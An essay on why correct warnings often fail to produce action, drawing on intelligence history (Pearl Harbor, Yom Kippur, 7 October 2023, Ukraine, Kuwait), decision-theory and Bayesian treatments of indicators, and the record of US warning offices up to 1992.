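# Making warnings lead to action: institutional reforms, their record, and what AI risk would require

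## Why a correct warning may not lead to action

A warning is a message to someone able to act that a specific harm may be coming, sent early enough for action to matter. Governments run permanent systems to warn of military attack, terrorism, storms, floods and epidemics. Yet inquiries after disasters have often found that somebody gave a correct warning in time and that the people who received it did little or nothing. Scholars of conflict prevention call this failure the warning-response gap. Since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, governments have tried many institutional reforms to close the gap, including offices whose main job is to warn, official dissenters, thresholds fixed in advance and legal duties to reply. AI developers and the governments that regulate them are now setting up their own warning arrangements and face the same problem.

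### What counts as a warning

Cynthia Grabo, the US intelligence analyst whose Cold War handbook shaped the field, held that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received it and recognised it as one. A worrying paragraph deep in a routine briefing does not count. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) reviewed decades of definitions and found three recurring requirements: a warning must be communicated, timely and persuasive. On timeliness, he quotes John Bird, once the senior US official for warning, who said that a warning that comes too late is not a warning.

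Whether a warning must persuade policymakers is contested. Western governments expect intelligence officers to stay out of policy, and an analyst who has to persuade a minister to act comes close to recommending policy. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that serving officials mostly set a lower standard than the older literature did. They consider a warning successful if it prompts a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

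Strategic warning is early, general notice that a kind of danger is growing and that plans and budgets may need to change. Tactical warning is late, specific notice of when, where or how the harm will strike, and it informs immediate action. Usage has varied. In the Cold War, tactical warning could mean notice that missiles were already in the air, while later writers preferred time spans, such as six months to two years for strategic warning and days to weeks for tactical. Proctor would drop both terms, partly because an office can use a fixed time span to disown an inconvenient problem. That is a good objection to fixed spans, but a weaker one to simply distinguishing general from specific warnings.

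The distinction between strategic and tactical warning is worth keeping because the two serve different purposes. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025), a review of the casebook of that name, highlights the sale of the Norwegian engine maker Bergen to a firm with Russian connections. Strategic warning about hostile buyers of sensitive companies had already led to a legal framework for intervening, so officials had a law to use when tactical warning about this sale arrived.

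### Where the failure occurs

The casebook's editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, divide warning failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it. The warning-response gap is Type B, so reforms that only improve intelligence collection and analysis will not close it.

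It also determines who gets the blame, which is one reason people dispute it. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, is said to have told his analysts, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." If he was right to blame them, almost no failure counts as Type B, because every unheeded warning was by definition unconvincing. Grønning and Stenslie disagree. As Proctor reads them, a service has a limited responsibility to persuade, and the decision-maker is responsible for the response.

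Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, argues that warning success is a matter of degree and grades it separately on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and early (analytical), whether the warning reached people able to act (process), and whether those people took it seriously on its merits (political). The five grades are full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure. She applies the scheme to three cases.

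| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, European Union | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

A single verdict on the American case would hide where the warning failed. The analysts were right and early, and the FBI passed the warning on, but it spent most of a year among people who could do nothing with it. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and alerted the US National Security Agency in 2015. The agency told the FBI. In September an FBI agent telephoned the switchboard of the Democratic National Committee, one of the targets, and asked for its cybersecurity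 team. The committee had no such team, so the operator transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later took the message doubted that the caller was from the FBI. Full cooperation began only in June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month.

Crimea comes closer to a pure Type B failure. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their EU colleagues, and did so in the right forum. Their colleagues saw them as "Russia hawks" and discounted the warnings.

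Ikani chose these cases to illustrate the scheme, so they do not test it, and the grades are her own reading of 23 public records. To earn her top grade, a warning need only reach leaders in time, be accepted and lead them to consider acting. The US warning to its own government about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine therefore counts as a success, although the invasion went ahead.

### How sure an official should be before acting

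Unless its evidence improves, an organisation can reduce false alarms (warnings of harm that does not occur) only by accepting more misses (harm that occurs without warning), and vice versa. It can use the cost-loss rule, a simple piece of decision theory, to work out how many false alarms are worth tolerating, given how bad each kind of error is.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs *C* whether or not the harm comes. Not acting costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. (Any loss that would happen either way appears on both sides and cancels.) Acting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is to say:

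act when *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a city can spend 20 million on precautions that would avoid 400 million in losses if the harm came. Then *C*/*L* is 20/400, and the city should act on any probability above 5%. At 10%, doing nothing costs 40 million on average, twice the price of the precautions. Over a hundred such warnings, a city that always acted would spend 2 billion and avoid 4 billion in losses. But in ninety of those cases the harm would not have come, and the mayor would probably have lost office over these false alarms well before the hundredth warning.

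Officials often want far more certainty than this. With the same figures, an official who insists on a better-than-even chance before acting is behaving as if the precautions cost 200 million instead of 20 million. Some of that 180 million difference may reflect real harms that the lower figure leaves out. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilise because mobilisation would hurt the economy and might itself push Egypt and Syria towards war. False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Ikani traces French and German disbelief in the American warnings of 2022 partly to the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. An honest estimate of *C* would include such harms.

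Some of the risk of acting on a warning falls on the official alone. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy write, in a passage that Proctor quotes, that when the disaster fails to arrive, the leader "duped into believing the warner" perhaps suffers most. Early warnings also tend to lack expert consensus, so officials naturally ask who else believes them, as Clarke said in a talk that MIT News reported. And there is always a crisis already under way that needs the money. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, describes the result in conflict prevention, where governments and donors typically ask for more data and more certainty before they commit anything. It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that a dollar spent on prevention returns 26 to 75 dollars in countries that have not yet had a conflict. Donors cannot use an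 average like that to decide which warning to believe, but if it is even roughly right, caution about costs does not explain their reluctance.

### Why the evidence is clear only when it is late

Waiting for better evidence can be reasonable. Suppose the same city faces a 10% chance of harm, and one more day would settle whether the harm is coming. If the city waits, it has a one-in-ten chance of having to spend the 20 million and also suffering any losses that the delay has made unavoidable. Otherwise it spends nothing. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as the delay makes less than 180 million of the 400 million in avoidable losses unavoidable.

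Evidence of a threat tends to become clearer as the time left to act on it shrinks. Proctor states this as a paradox. While decision-makers still have ample time and options, the warning they get will be ambiguous and unlikely to persuade them to act. A warning clear enough to persuade them will probably come when few options remain. An official who waits for certainty may well get it only after most of *L* has passed.

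Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how Israel's defence in 1973 depended on 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Egypt had spent years making such a warning impossible by holding an exercise near the Suez Canal every year, so that troops massing there came to look normal. Shortly before the attack, it also announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. Israeli commanders understood on 5 October what was happening, but the partial call-up came only on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack. Copple finds a similar pattern at Pearl Harbor, where the US Navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier and the two commanders in Hawaii waited for something more definite.

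Her advice is to stop writing plans that depend on unambiguous warning. She recalls a meeting where US military planners tried to define the term, argued for more than 90 minutes and ended up disagreeing more than when they began. If planners cannot agree on a definition in calm conditions, they are unlikely to agree in a crisis, which is an argument for deciding beforehand what would count as clear warning.

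### Whether surprise is inevitable

Some scholars doubt that reform can do much about these problems. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, made the classic case in 1978, in an article subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable". He argued that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and much less from analysts missing the relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so reformers cannot fix intelligence separately from policy. The usual remedies, including devil's advocacy and reorganisation, either demand time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones. Under worst-case analysis, for example, analysts who always report the worst plausible outcome will miss less, but they will raise more false alarms, and their readers will learn to discount their warnings.

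Most of this seems right, but reform can still be worthwhile. Swapping one error for another helps if the new error is much less harmful, as a false alarm is compared with a miss when *C* is a twentieth of *L*. Proctor accepts that surprise will never disappear but argues that warning can still leave leaders less unprepared when prevention fails. No company could have stopped the invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, but the former head of one corporate intelligence team writes in The Cipher Brief that managers believed the team's forecast and moved people beforehand, though he is describing his own success. Betts was also writing about war, in which an enemy hides his preparations and can change his mind. Those problems don't arise with hurricanes, though the mayors who must order evacuations have the same psychology as everyone else.

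### How to judge a remedy

If no remedy can abolish surprise, neither one more disaster nor a quiet decade is enough to prove whether a remedy worked. The published record is a poor guide because it consists largely of failures. Successes are less visible and often stay classified, as Ikani points out. Even if investigators found after every disaster that officials had ignored a dissenter, that would mean little without a count of the dissenters officials ignored in years when nothing happened, and almost nobody makes that count.

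A successful warning can also look like a mistake afterwards. An attacker who sees that he has lost surprise may call off the attack, and the record then shows a forecast of war followed by peace. Ikani quotes an earlier author's observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". An agency that judges warnings by whether the predicted events happened will count these successes as failures.

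An inquiry into a missed warning has little reason to consider the opposite error, over-reaction. After an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities closed northern European airspace under a rule that prohibited flying through any ash. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days, the closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers, and the industry lost more than 1.7 billion dollars. Within days the authorities had switched to limits based on the concentration of ash, and flights resumed. A reform that makes officials quicker to act will produce more episodes like this one as well as preventing disasters. A fair assessment would count both, comparing total losses and costs over many warnings with and without the reform. Hardly any organisation has the data to do this, so most judgements about particular reforms have to rest on weaker evidence.

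### From detection to action

Copple borrows from the strategist Thomas Mahnken a chain of four links: a service observes the enemy's action or misses it, analysts interpret it rightly or wrongly, decision-makers choose whether to act, and the action they choose is the right one or not. Reformers have worked on every link, and on the conditions that hold the chain together:

1. Somebody has to be watching for the right signs, which is the purpose of indicator lists.
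2. Somebody has to have the job of turning those signs into an explicit warning. Warning offices exist for this.
3. The organisation has to be able to hear that its prevailing view is wrong, hence devil's advocate units and red teams.
4. The recipient has to know what evidence calls for what action. Trigger points settle this before the crisis.
5. The recipient has to answer, and a duty to respond makes silence a breach of the law.
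6. The means to act have to exist already, in plans, budgets and legal powers.
7. All of this has to survive the years in which nothing happens.

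## Choosing indicators to watch

An indicator is an observable step that must, or very probably will, happen before a harm does. US analysts began listing such steps in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. According to Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, the first lists were small and informal, and the work expanded rapidly after North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise. Her own textbook, used for years to train analysts in secret, was published in shortened form as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). A list lets analysts decide calmly what they will treat as important, before thousands of reports arrive at once, but it can also commit analysts to a mistaken idea of how the attack will come.

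### Building a list

In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an early Cold War article that the CIA released in 1995, Patton says that he and his colleagues began by asking which steps the Soviet Union would have to take before it could fight a major war, and which of those it would take only after deciding to fight. He defines an indicator as a major action of this kind, and an indication as evidence that the Soviets are taking it or have taken it. He complains that people in the trade tended to blur the two. Sheltering Moscow's civilians, for example, is an indicator. A diplomat's report of a closed subway station is at best an indication of it, because the station may only be under repair. Analysts can go wrong by listing the wrong steps or by misreading the evidence for the right ones.

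U.S. Army analysts still learn to build lists this way. *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), an Army manual for junior and mid-level analysts, describes one technique in which the analyst assumes the event has already happened and works backwards, specifying what must have occurred at each stage, before writing the list. The manual adds that more than one path to the event will probably seem plausible, and that each path needs its own indicators.

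Patton's group sorted its indicators into four stages:

- **Long range:** the enemy speeds up work on particular military capabilities that a general war would require.
- **Medium range:** it readies the nation or its forces for any eventuality, perhaps after deciding on war but before issuing specific orders.
- **Short range:** it alerts forces and moves them into position, either to attack or to meet an attack it expects.
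- **Immediate:** it takes the steps that accompany an attack or come just before it. In practice analysts often merged this stage with the short-range one.

Early steps are compatible with peace, but late ones are harder to explain as anything except a commitment to war because they are urgent and expensive. The stages therefore give a rough idea of how much time is left, though the clearest evidence still comes last.

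The group planned to derive more detailed lists from one general list. Functional lists would cover subjects such as ground forces, diplomacy, civil defence and military medicine. Target lists would name installations and units where certain activity, or any activity, would matter. Each kind of source would also have its own list, because people notice more when they know what to look for. Embassy staff in Moscow would check on their daily rounds for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual places. Rail travellers would have a list of things to look for from the train window. The full set would be massive, so the group also wanted a one-sheet version of each list. It had failed to produce anything satisfactory for missiles because it knew too little about how either side would ready them.

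Analysts then looked for patterns. When one major indicator appeared, they told collectors in the field which others to expect with it. Patton wanted warnings to reach the government early and in stages, starting with general unease, then a conditional warning (if the Soviets also do this, war may be imminent), and finally a flat statement that an attack was coming. He admitted that the method was limited in local crises, because an army may complete its build-up before its leaders decide whether to use it, and there may then be no further preparations to see.

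### Six criteria

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for analysts, lists five qualities of a good indicator: observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. A sixth, timely, follows from the purpose of the exercise, and Proctor counts it among the principles of warning in general. In plain terms:

- **Timely:** the sign appears early enough for someone to use it. A missile launch is excellent evidence of a missile attack and nearly useless for evacuating a city.
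- **Observable:** somebody can actually collect it.
- **Valid:** it bears on the harm in question, and analysts have not merely come to associate the two.
- **Reliable:** different people looking at the same facts would record the same thing. An item such as "nervous behaviour" fails unless the list defines "nervous".
- **Stable:** it keeps its meaning, so that analysts can compare this month with last year.
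- **Unique:** it points to this harm and to little else.

Timely indicators are often not unique, because early preparations usually have several possible purposes. In a simple test from Pherson Associates, the analyst draws a grid with rival scenarios across the top and candidate indicators down the side, then rates how likely each indicator would be in each scenario. The analyst drops any indicator that is likely in all of them, however ominous it looks. An analyst watching for an invasion should include "large exercise" as a scenario, because otherwise the test will keep many indicators that are also likely in an exercise.

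### What one sign is worth

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the same idea. It gives the probability of an event after new evidence, and its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | attack) / P(sign | no attack)

If the sign is as common in quiet periods as before attacks, the fraction equals 1 and the sign is worthless.

Suppose that 2% of the periods under watch end in an attack, and that an indicator appears before 80% of attacks and in 10% of quiet periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 200 end in an attack, and the indicator appears in 160 of those. It also appears in 980 of the 9,800 quiet periods. Of the 1,140 periods in which it appears, 160 end in an attack, so seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 14%. No attack will follow about six times out of seven, but the city in the earlier example should still take precautions, because it ought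 to act on any probability above 5%.

If a second, independent indicator with the same rates also appears, 128 attack periods and 98 quiet ones remain. The probability of an attack is now about 57%.

This calculation assumes that the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one sign makes the other no more likely. Exercises break this condition. Suppose that every quiet-period sighting of the first indicator comes from an exercise, and that an army on exercise shows the second indicator as often as an army about to attack, 80% of the time. Then 784 of the 980 quiet periods with the first sign also show the second, compared with 128 attack periods that show both, and the probability of an attack stays at 14%. The second indicator adds no information to the first, even though on its own it would look better than before, because it now appears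 in only 8% of quiet periods.

A deceiver can manipulate either rate. Egypt exercised near the Suez Canal every year, which made massed troops common in quiet periods. An attacker can also suppress a sign that his opponent expects, so that its absence makes an attack seem less likely. With the figures above, the probability of attack falls below half of one per cent when the first indicator is absent. But that estimate is only as reliable as the 80% figure, and no intelligence service has seen enough surprise attacks to measure such a rate. In practice, it comes from someone's assumptions about how the enemy will attack.

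### Graded alert levels

Warning systems usually report a level of concern instead of a percentage. In the US Defense Department's system, an agency or command defines a narrow "warning problem" and rates it on a five-level scale called WATCHCON (watch condition). A February 2006 National Security Agency newsletter, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in The Intercept's *In a Nutshell* (2018), defines the levels.

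| Level | Situation | Time and intelligence resources |
|---|---|---|
| V | No active problem | Normal peacetime monitoring |
| IV | A potential threat at an early or latent stage | None specified |
| III | Increased threat, potential crisis | Time may start to become a constraint |
| II | Significant threat, probable crisis | Time may be limited; managers should consider adding resources |
| I | Imminent or actual crisis | There may be no more warning time; the problem should get the maximum available resources |

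A short scale is easy to read, and a change of level is hard to overlook. But the levels have no probabilities attached, so two agencies at level III may judge the likelihood quite differently. According to the newsletter, a change of level is also not directly connected to the allocation of collectors or analysts, and the definitions do not mention what a commander or minister should do.

### How lists fail

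Patton acknowledged that indicator lists go out of date, often quickly. Pherson Associates warn that an outdated list can lead analysts to discard new evidence and make the people who read their reports complacent. Opponents also learn what the watchers are looking for and adapt. Cullen and Wegge note that the method was developed against a fairly static threat. They still consider it useful against hybrid threats, the more subtle mixtures of pressure that Western services now face, but think it needs further development.

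Routine activity is a harder problem. Patton argued that analysts should always treat a military exercise as a deployment or a rehearsal for attack. More generally, he wanted them to assume that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to start a war and might choose a period of calm. This corrects for complacency, but it means starting with a higher probability of attack. Patton conceded that spreading this attitude too widely might produce alarmist reports, and he preferred to confine it to a small group of specialists.

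The Soviet Union's Operation RYAN shows what can happen without that restraint. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a first strike, naming it from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Moscow sent its officers abroad lists of things to monitor, including lights burning late in government buildings and the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain were unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that most of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but still reported the alarming details that headquarters had requested. Headquarters, he said, then took those details as confirmation.

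RYAN's managers had little idea how often ministry windows were lit in an ordinary week, and they counted answers to their own questionnaire as independent evidence. Their computer model weighed about 40,000 items. Patton had been wary of proposals for machines that would give a "temperature" reading of the danger, because the information and the weights would be too uncertain.

### The night of 6–7 October 2023

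On the evening of 6 October 2023, officers of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active at the same time across Gaza. Most belonged to the Nukhba, the commando force of Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the territory. The journalist Ilnai (2024) reports in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* that the Shin Bet could track these cards and that Israeli intelligence regarded their activation as an early sign of a limited raid. Far more cards were active this time, over a wider area, but each earlier activation had turned out to be an exercise.

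The intelligence officer of Southern Command, the regional army headquarters, was on paternity leave at his home near the border. Ilnai calls him Colonel A. He turned to the command's indicator model for a Nukhba raid, whose key element was the fighters' ordinary phones. Its designers assumed that raiders would first enter tunnels leading towards the border fence, where their phones would drop off the network. Colonel A. asked the Shin Bet and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and both replied that the phones were still in range and the fighters were following their usual routine. He told his commander, Yaron Finkelman, that Hamas seemed more alert, "but I don't understand why".

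Military Intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs that evening and night, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, which summarises the army's own inquiry. Besides the SIM cards, they included suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. Officials found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that the same thing had happened before. They attributed Hamas's general nervousness to leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting, which had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas's leaders. The border also seemed reassuringly calm after a summer of Friday riots, so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report. Grabo had written decades earlier that a lull in new indications shortly before a crisis is not unusual.

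Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, reconstructs the next few hours. At 3:20 a.m. an aide called the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, to say that all intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in routine mode. Halevi wrote down, "Do not think this is nothing," and below it noted two places that worried him, a beach and a known tunnel. Neither he nor anyone else on the calls pictured a mass invasion. Starting at 3:30, Finkelman went through the alarming and reassuring signs with Halevi for half an hour, and put the likelihood of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero.

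They were reluctant to make visible preparations, which might have led Hamas to expect an Israeli attack or revealed the SIM-card operation, on which the Shin Bet had spent years. The head of the army's Operations Division told a senior air force official to avoid conspicuous activity, and the official went back to sleep. Towards 4 a.m. Halevi approved one extra drone and asked for troops at the beach and the tunnel mouth. No force went to the tunnel. Finkelman sent no extra soldiers to the beach after learning that a squad was already due there as part of its morning routine. Nobody declared an intelligence alert, even at the lowest level.

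Around the same time, Hamas commanders gave their fighters the order during prayers at the mosques. The fighters crossed the border above ground at about 6:30, carrying their phones, and never entered the tunnels. Of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, 157 died in battle that day.

The phone indicator failed because it covered only one path to an attack. Suppose the SIM cards had raised the probability from 2% to 14%, as in the invented example, and that phones vanish in 5% of quiet periods. An analyst who believes that 95% of raids would begin in the tunnels will take working phones as proof of safety and lower the probability to under 1%. If he thinks that only half would begin there, he will lower it to about 8%, which still justifies cheap precautions. It is also doubtful how well anyone could monitor the fighters' phones. Ilnai's sources describe close monitoring, but the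 army's inquiry found that Unit 8200 had deliberately left the lower ranks unwatched. The officials' agreement added little because much of their reassurance came from Unit 8200. One source told Ilnai that the unit produced 98% of the intelligence reports reaching Southern Command.

Southern Command's problems had begun earlier. Until 2018 its indications and warning department both gathered intelligence and studied it for departures from routine. A reorganisation then renamed the department and moved the gathering to the Gaza Division, though some officers objected that warning work needs duplication. Meanwhile Hamas was changing what counted as routine by sending armed men along the fence in one truck, then ten, and eventually about thirty every morning. Analysts had evidence for a larger attack. The army's devil's advocate unit had written warning memos in September. A non-commissioned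 officer in Unit 8200 had also told the division that Hamas was rehearsing a plan for a major invasion, but the division's intelligence officer called that scenario "imaginary".

The inquiry concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their sources, and that an alert would have been likely if one authority had seen all the information. The second conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight than it was at 3:30 in the morning. The first is more damaging, because it means that acting carried less risk than the commanders supposed.

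### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

US analysts overcame a similar problem before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, called it an exercise, and announced a withdrawal, so the build-up that autumn could have looked routine. By early December, American officials were describing Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

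Some of the most useful signs were things that an exercise does not need. In late January, US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, though Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report. Stored red cells last about six weeks, so an army that sends blood forward expects to use it soon or waste it. RYAN's lists had included blood too, but the fee paid to donors in a foreign city is almost no evidence of war. Moving blood to a field hospital is closer to the kind of costly, late step that Patton wanted on his short-range lists. The Americans also checked reassuring signs. When Russia announced in mid-February that some units were going home, US officials replied that 7,000 more troops had arrived. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and the attack came six days later.

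Indicators deserve only part of the credit, because the Americans also had other intelligence about Russian plans and intentions. The build-up could show that Russia was able to invade, but not that Putin had chosen to. French analysts could see the troops too, but France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his country's services had expected the monstrous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. In effect, they had started from a lower probability. A service that starts at 0.2% instead of 2%, and then sees two independent signs as strong as those in the example, ends at 11% instead of 57%. At 11%, it can correctly call an invasion unlikely, but cheap precautions would still be worth taking.

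## Giving warning its own office: the US record

The Israeli army's inquiry concluded that an alert would have been likely on the night of 6–7 October 2023 if one authority had seen all the information. From 1950 until 2011, the United States had roughly this kind of authority, in several forms, as a warning office separate from the units that produce routine analysis. Supporters expect such offices to notice what busy specialists overlook and to tell people in power plainly.

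| Period | Body | What it watched for | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | Watch Committee, later with the National Indications Center as its staff | Attack by the Soviet Union or its allies | Weekly Watch Report |
| 1975–1982 | Strategic Warning Staff | Military action by the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea | Monthly report and weekly alert list |
| 1979–2011 | National Intelligence Officer for Warning | Any foreign event of major importance to US security | Alert Memoranda |

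### The Watch Committee and the National Indications Center

The intelligence agencies created the Watch Committee in 1950, the year North Korea's attack surprised them. Its members met weekly to judge whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack, and their report went to the White House as well as the agencies. From the mid-1950s the committee had a permanent staff, the National Indications Center, in the Pentagon. Analysts there, including Grabo, searched incoming reports for signs of war and drafted the weekly report for the committee to approve.

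By the early 1970s both bodies had powerful critics. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history based largely on declassified memos, quotes officials who thought them "isolated and obsolete". A 1972 CIA paper criticized the "bland quality" of the Watch Report and attributed it to the need for agreement, which led drafters to cover differences between agencies with compromise language. The committee also had little to do, and its attention had drifted to small problems. William Colby, who became Director of Central Intelligence in 1973, heading the CIA and coordinating the other agencies, noted that the committee's narrow charter had given it few occasions to issue a strategic warning in twenty years.

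The agencies then failed to warn of the Yom Kippur War in October 1973 and of India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That August, Kissinger complained that officials could read the available intelligence after every crisis, but that too often it had not reached him or the president in time. Colby's staff answered with three principles: senior policymakers have not been warned unless someone tells them that they are being warned; one person, the Director, should be responsible for warning; and the warning machinery should be as small as possible and rely on existing offices.

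Colby also split the work in two. A new specialist staff would handle "big-W" warning, meaning attack by the main communist powers. The National Intelligence Officers, senior experts who each covered a region or subject, would handle "small-w" warning, meaning all other crises. They would write a new kind of document, the Alert Memorandum, solely to draw attention to a single danger.

### The Strategic Warning Staff

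Colby's directive took effect on 3 March 1975 and replaced the Watch Committee and its centre with a Strategic Warning Staff of about ten analysts. The agencies had argued over it for months. The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to run the new body, but the State Department and the National Security Agency distrusted that idea. They settled on a staff that was based in the Pentagon but answered to the Director. William Hyland of the State Department objected that the definition of big-W warning was too fuzzy. He pointed out that Yugoslavia was not an American ally, but a Soviet attack on it would matter a great deal. Colby doubted that anyone could draw the line precisely.

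The agencies had fought over the Staff, but they were slow to send it analysts. In October 1975 it still had none from the State Department, the Army or the Navy. In June 1976 a senior CIA official proposed relieving the Staff of responsibility for strategic warning, which he thought belonged to the whole intelligence community. Three colleagues, including the head of the CIA's daily reporting office, replied that somebody without the burden of daily reporting had to take a "second look" at the indicators.

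The Alert Memoranda made a better start. The agencies issued fifteen in the first year, and Colby's staff interviewed the people who had written and read them. The staff found that senior officials were seeing the memoranda and noting the message. Aides to General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that he read every one. He seldom learned anything new from them, the aides said, but the memoranda focused his attention on a particular trouble spot, and would lose their impact if there were many more. Colby had invented the memorandum, so his staff may have been generous, but the aides' praise is more convincing because it was qualified.

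Colby left office early in 1976, and the agencies issued no Alert Memoranda between August 1976 and late 1978. The unrest that drove the Shah of Iran from power began during this gap.

### A single officer for warning

Events in Iran revived official interest in warning. In August 1978 a House committee reported that awareness of warning was low among intelligence officials and policymakers, and urged the Director to appoint a senior official to lead the work. This led to the creation of the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Marchio dates the post to a directive of May 1979. In *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981), an internal CIA memo, the officer's assistant gives October 1978, which suggests the job existed before its written charter.

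The charter covered political and economic surprises as well as military ones. The officer was to look for alternatives to the prevailing interpretation and recommend when the Director should warn the president. If time was short, he could warn the president himself and tell the Director at the same time.

The officer had a staff of two professionals to do this for the whole world. The Strategic Warning Staff had twelve positions, but it concentrated on the Soviet Union and China, while 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda issued since the officer's post was created concerned other places. According to the CIA memo, some colleagues saw the staff as "sitting around waiting for World War III". They worked in the Pentagon, miles from the officer at CIA headquarters, and dealt with him by secure telephone and shuttle bus. In 1979 the Director approved the transfer of three of their positions to the officer,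 but it never happened. A new directive in October 1982 abolished the Strategic Warning Staff and gave the officer his own National Warning Staff.

Specialists working under the narrow mandate had waited for a war that did not come, and the broad mandate overwhelmed the two people who had to carry it out. The officer's system still produced some accurate Alert Memoranda. Marchio cites those on the political crisis in Poland, the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but lists only successes.

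### Kuwait, 1990

In July 1990 Iraq massed troops on its border with Kuwait while demanding money and concessions over oil. On 25 July Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of an Iraqi military operation at about 60%. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack", and the invasion began within hours.

Allen had done his job. His warnings were explicit and correct, and the first came a week before the invasion. But his readers could explain the satellite pictures another way. Saddam Hussein would need real troops at the border even if he only wanted to frighten Kuwait into paying, so the build-up fitted a bluff almost as well as an invasion. Many regional specialists expected him to seize a strip of territory at most. The leaders of Egypt and Jordan, who knew him, told Washington that he would not attack. On the day of Allen's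 first warning, Saddam assured the American ambassador that he would do nothing before talks with Kuwait. Allen's readers had to weigh all this against the judgement of an official whose job was to raise alarms.

These were reasonable grounds for discounting Allen's figure somewhat, but a reader who cut it from 60% to 20% would still have had good reason to take low-risk precautions, such as telling Saddam clearly that the United States would respond to an invasion. American officials hesitated partly because Arab governments advised them not to provoke him, which made even a statement seem risky. On the evening of 1 August, two of President Bush's advisers were suggesting that he telephone Saddam when they learned that the attack had begun.

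In October 1990 the agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint product, that Yugoslavia would soon fall apart. The former intelligence officers John Gentry and Joseph Gordon use the case in their textbook on strategic warning. *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz's review of the book, summarises the case as a correct analysis that senior policymakers ignored because it was unwelcome. Officials thus disregarded a specialist's warning and a consensus warning within three months of each other, so working in a separate office cannot fully explain Allen's lack of influence.

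### The 1992 task force

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, asked a small group of experts whether the warning structure still made sense. The group heard 47 witnesses. It believed that in every major warning failure of the previous five decades, the agencies had enough raw information but failed to put it together (DCI Task Force, 1992). It called the national warning system "more of an illusion than a reality" and found that the agencies had never seriously tried to build analytical programmes devoted to warning, except on the Soviet Union.

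Customers at the White House, in the Pentagon and in Congress repeatedly praised the warning officer's work as insightful and generally ahead of events. He was supposed to be at the centre of a warning programme that ran through all the agencies, but the other agencies had never built much of it, and he had become a substitute for the programme.

The task force also found that warning analysts use the same sources and the same kinds of reasoning as other analysts. They are more likely to identify threats because they set out to look for them, which most other analysts do not. This is a good argument for having warning analysts, but it is also a reason for their readers to be wary, since people who look for threats all day will probably find some that don't exist.

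The members recommended several changes:

- The warning officer would become a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body to which the National Intelligence Officers belonged, and could add his own assessment when he judged the agreed one incomplete or misleading.
- Every major agency would have a small warning unit of experienced analysts with direct access to its leaders.
- Regional and warning experts would meet at least monthly and issue a warning document after each meeting.
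- The National Warning Staff would move to the same place as the officer it served.

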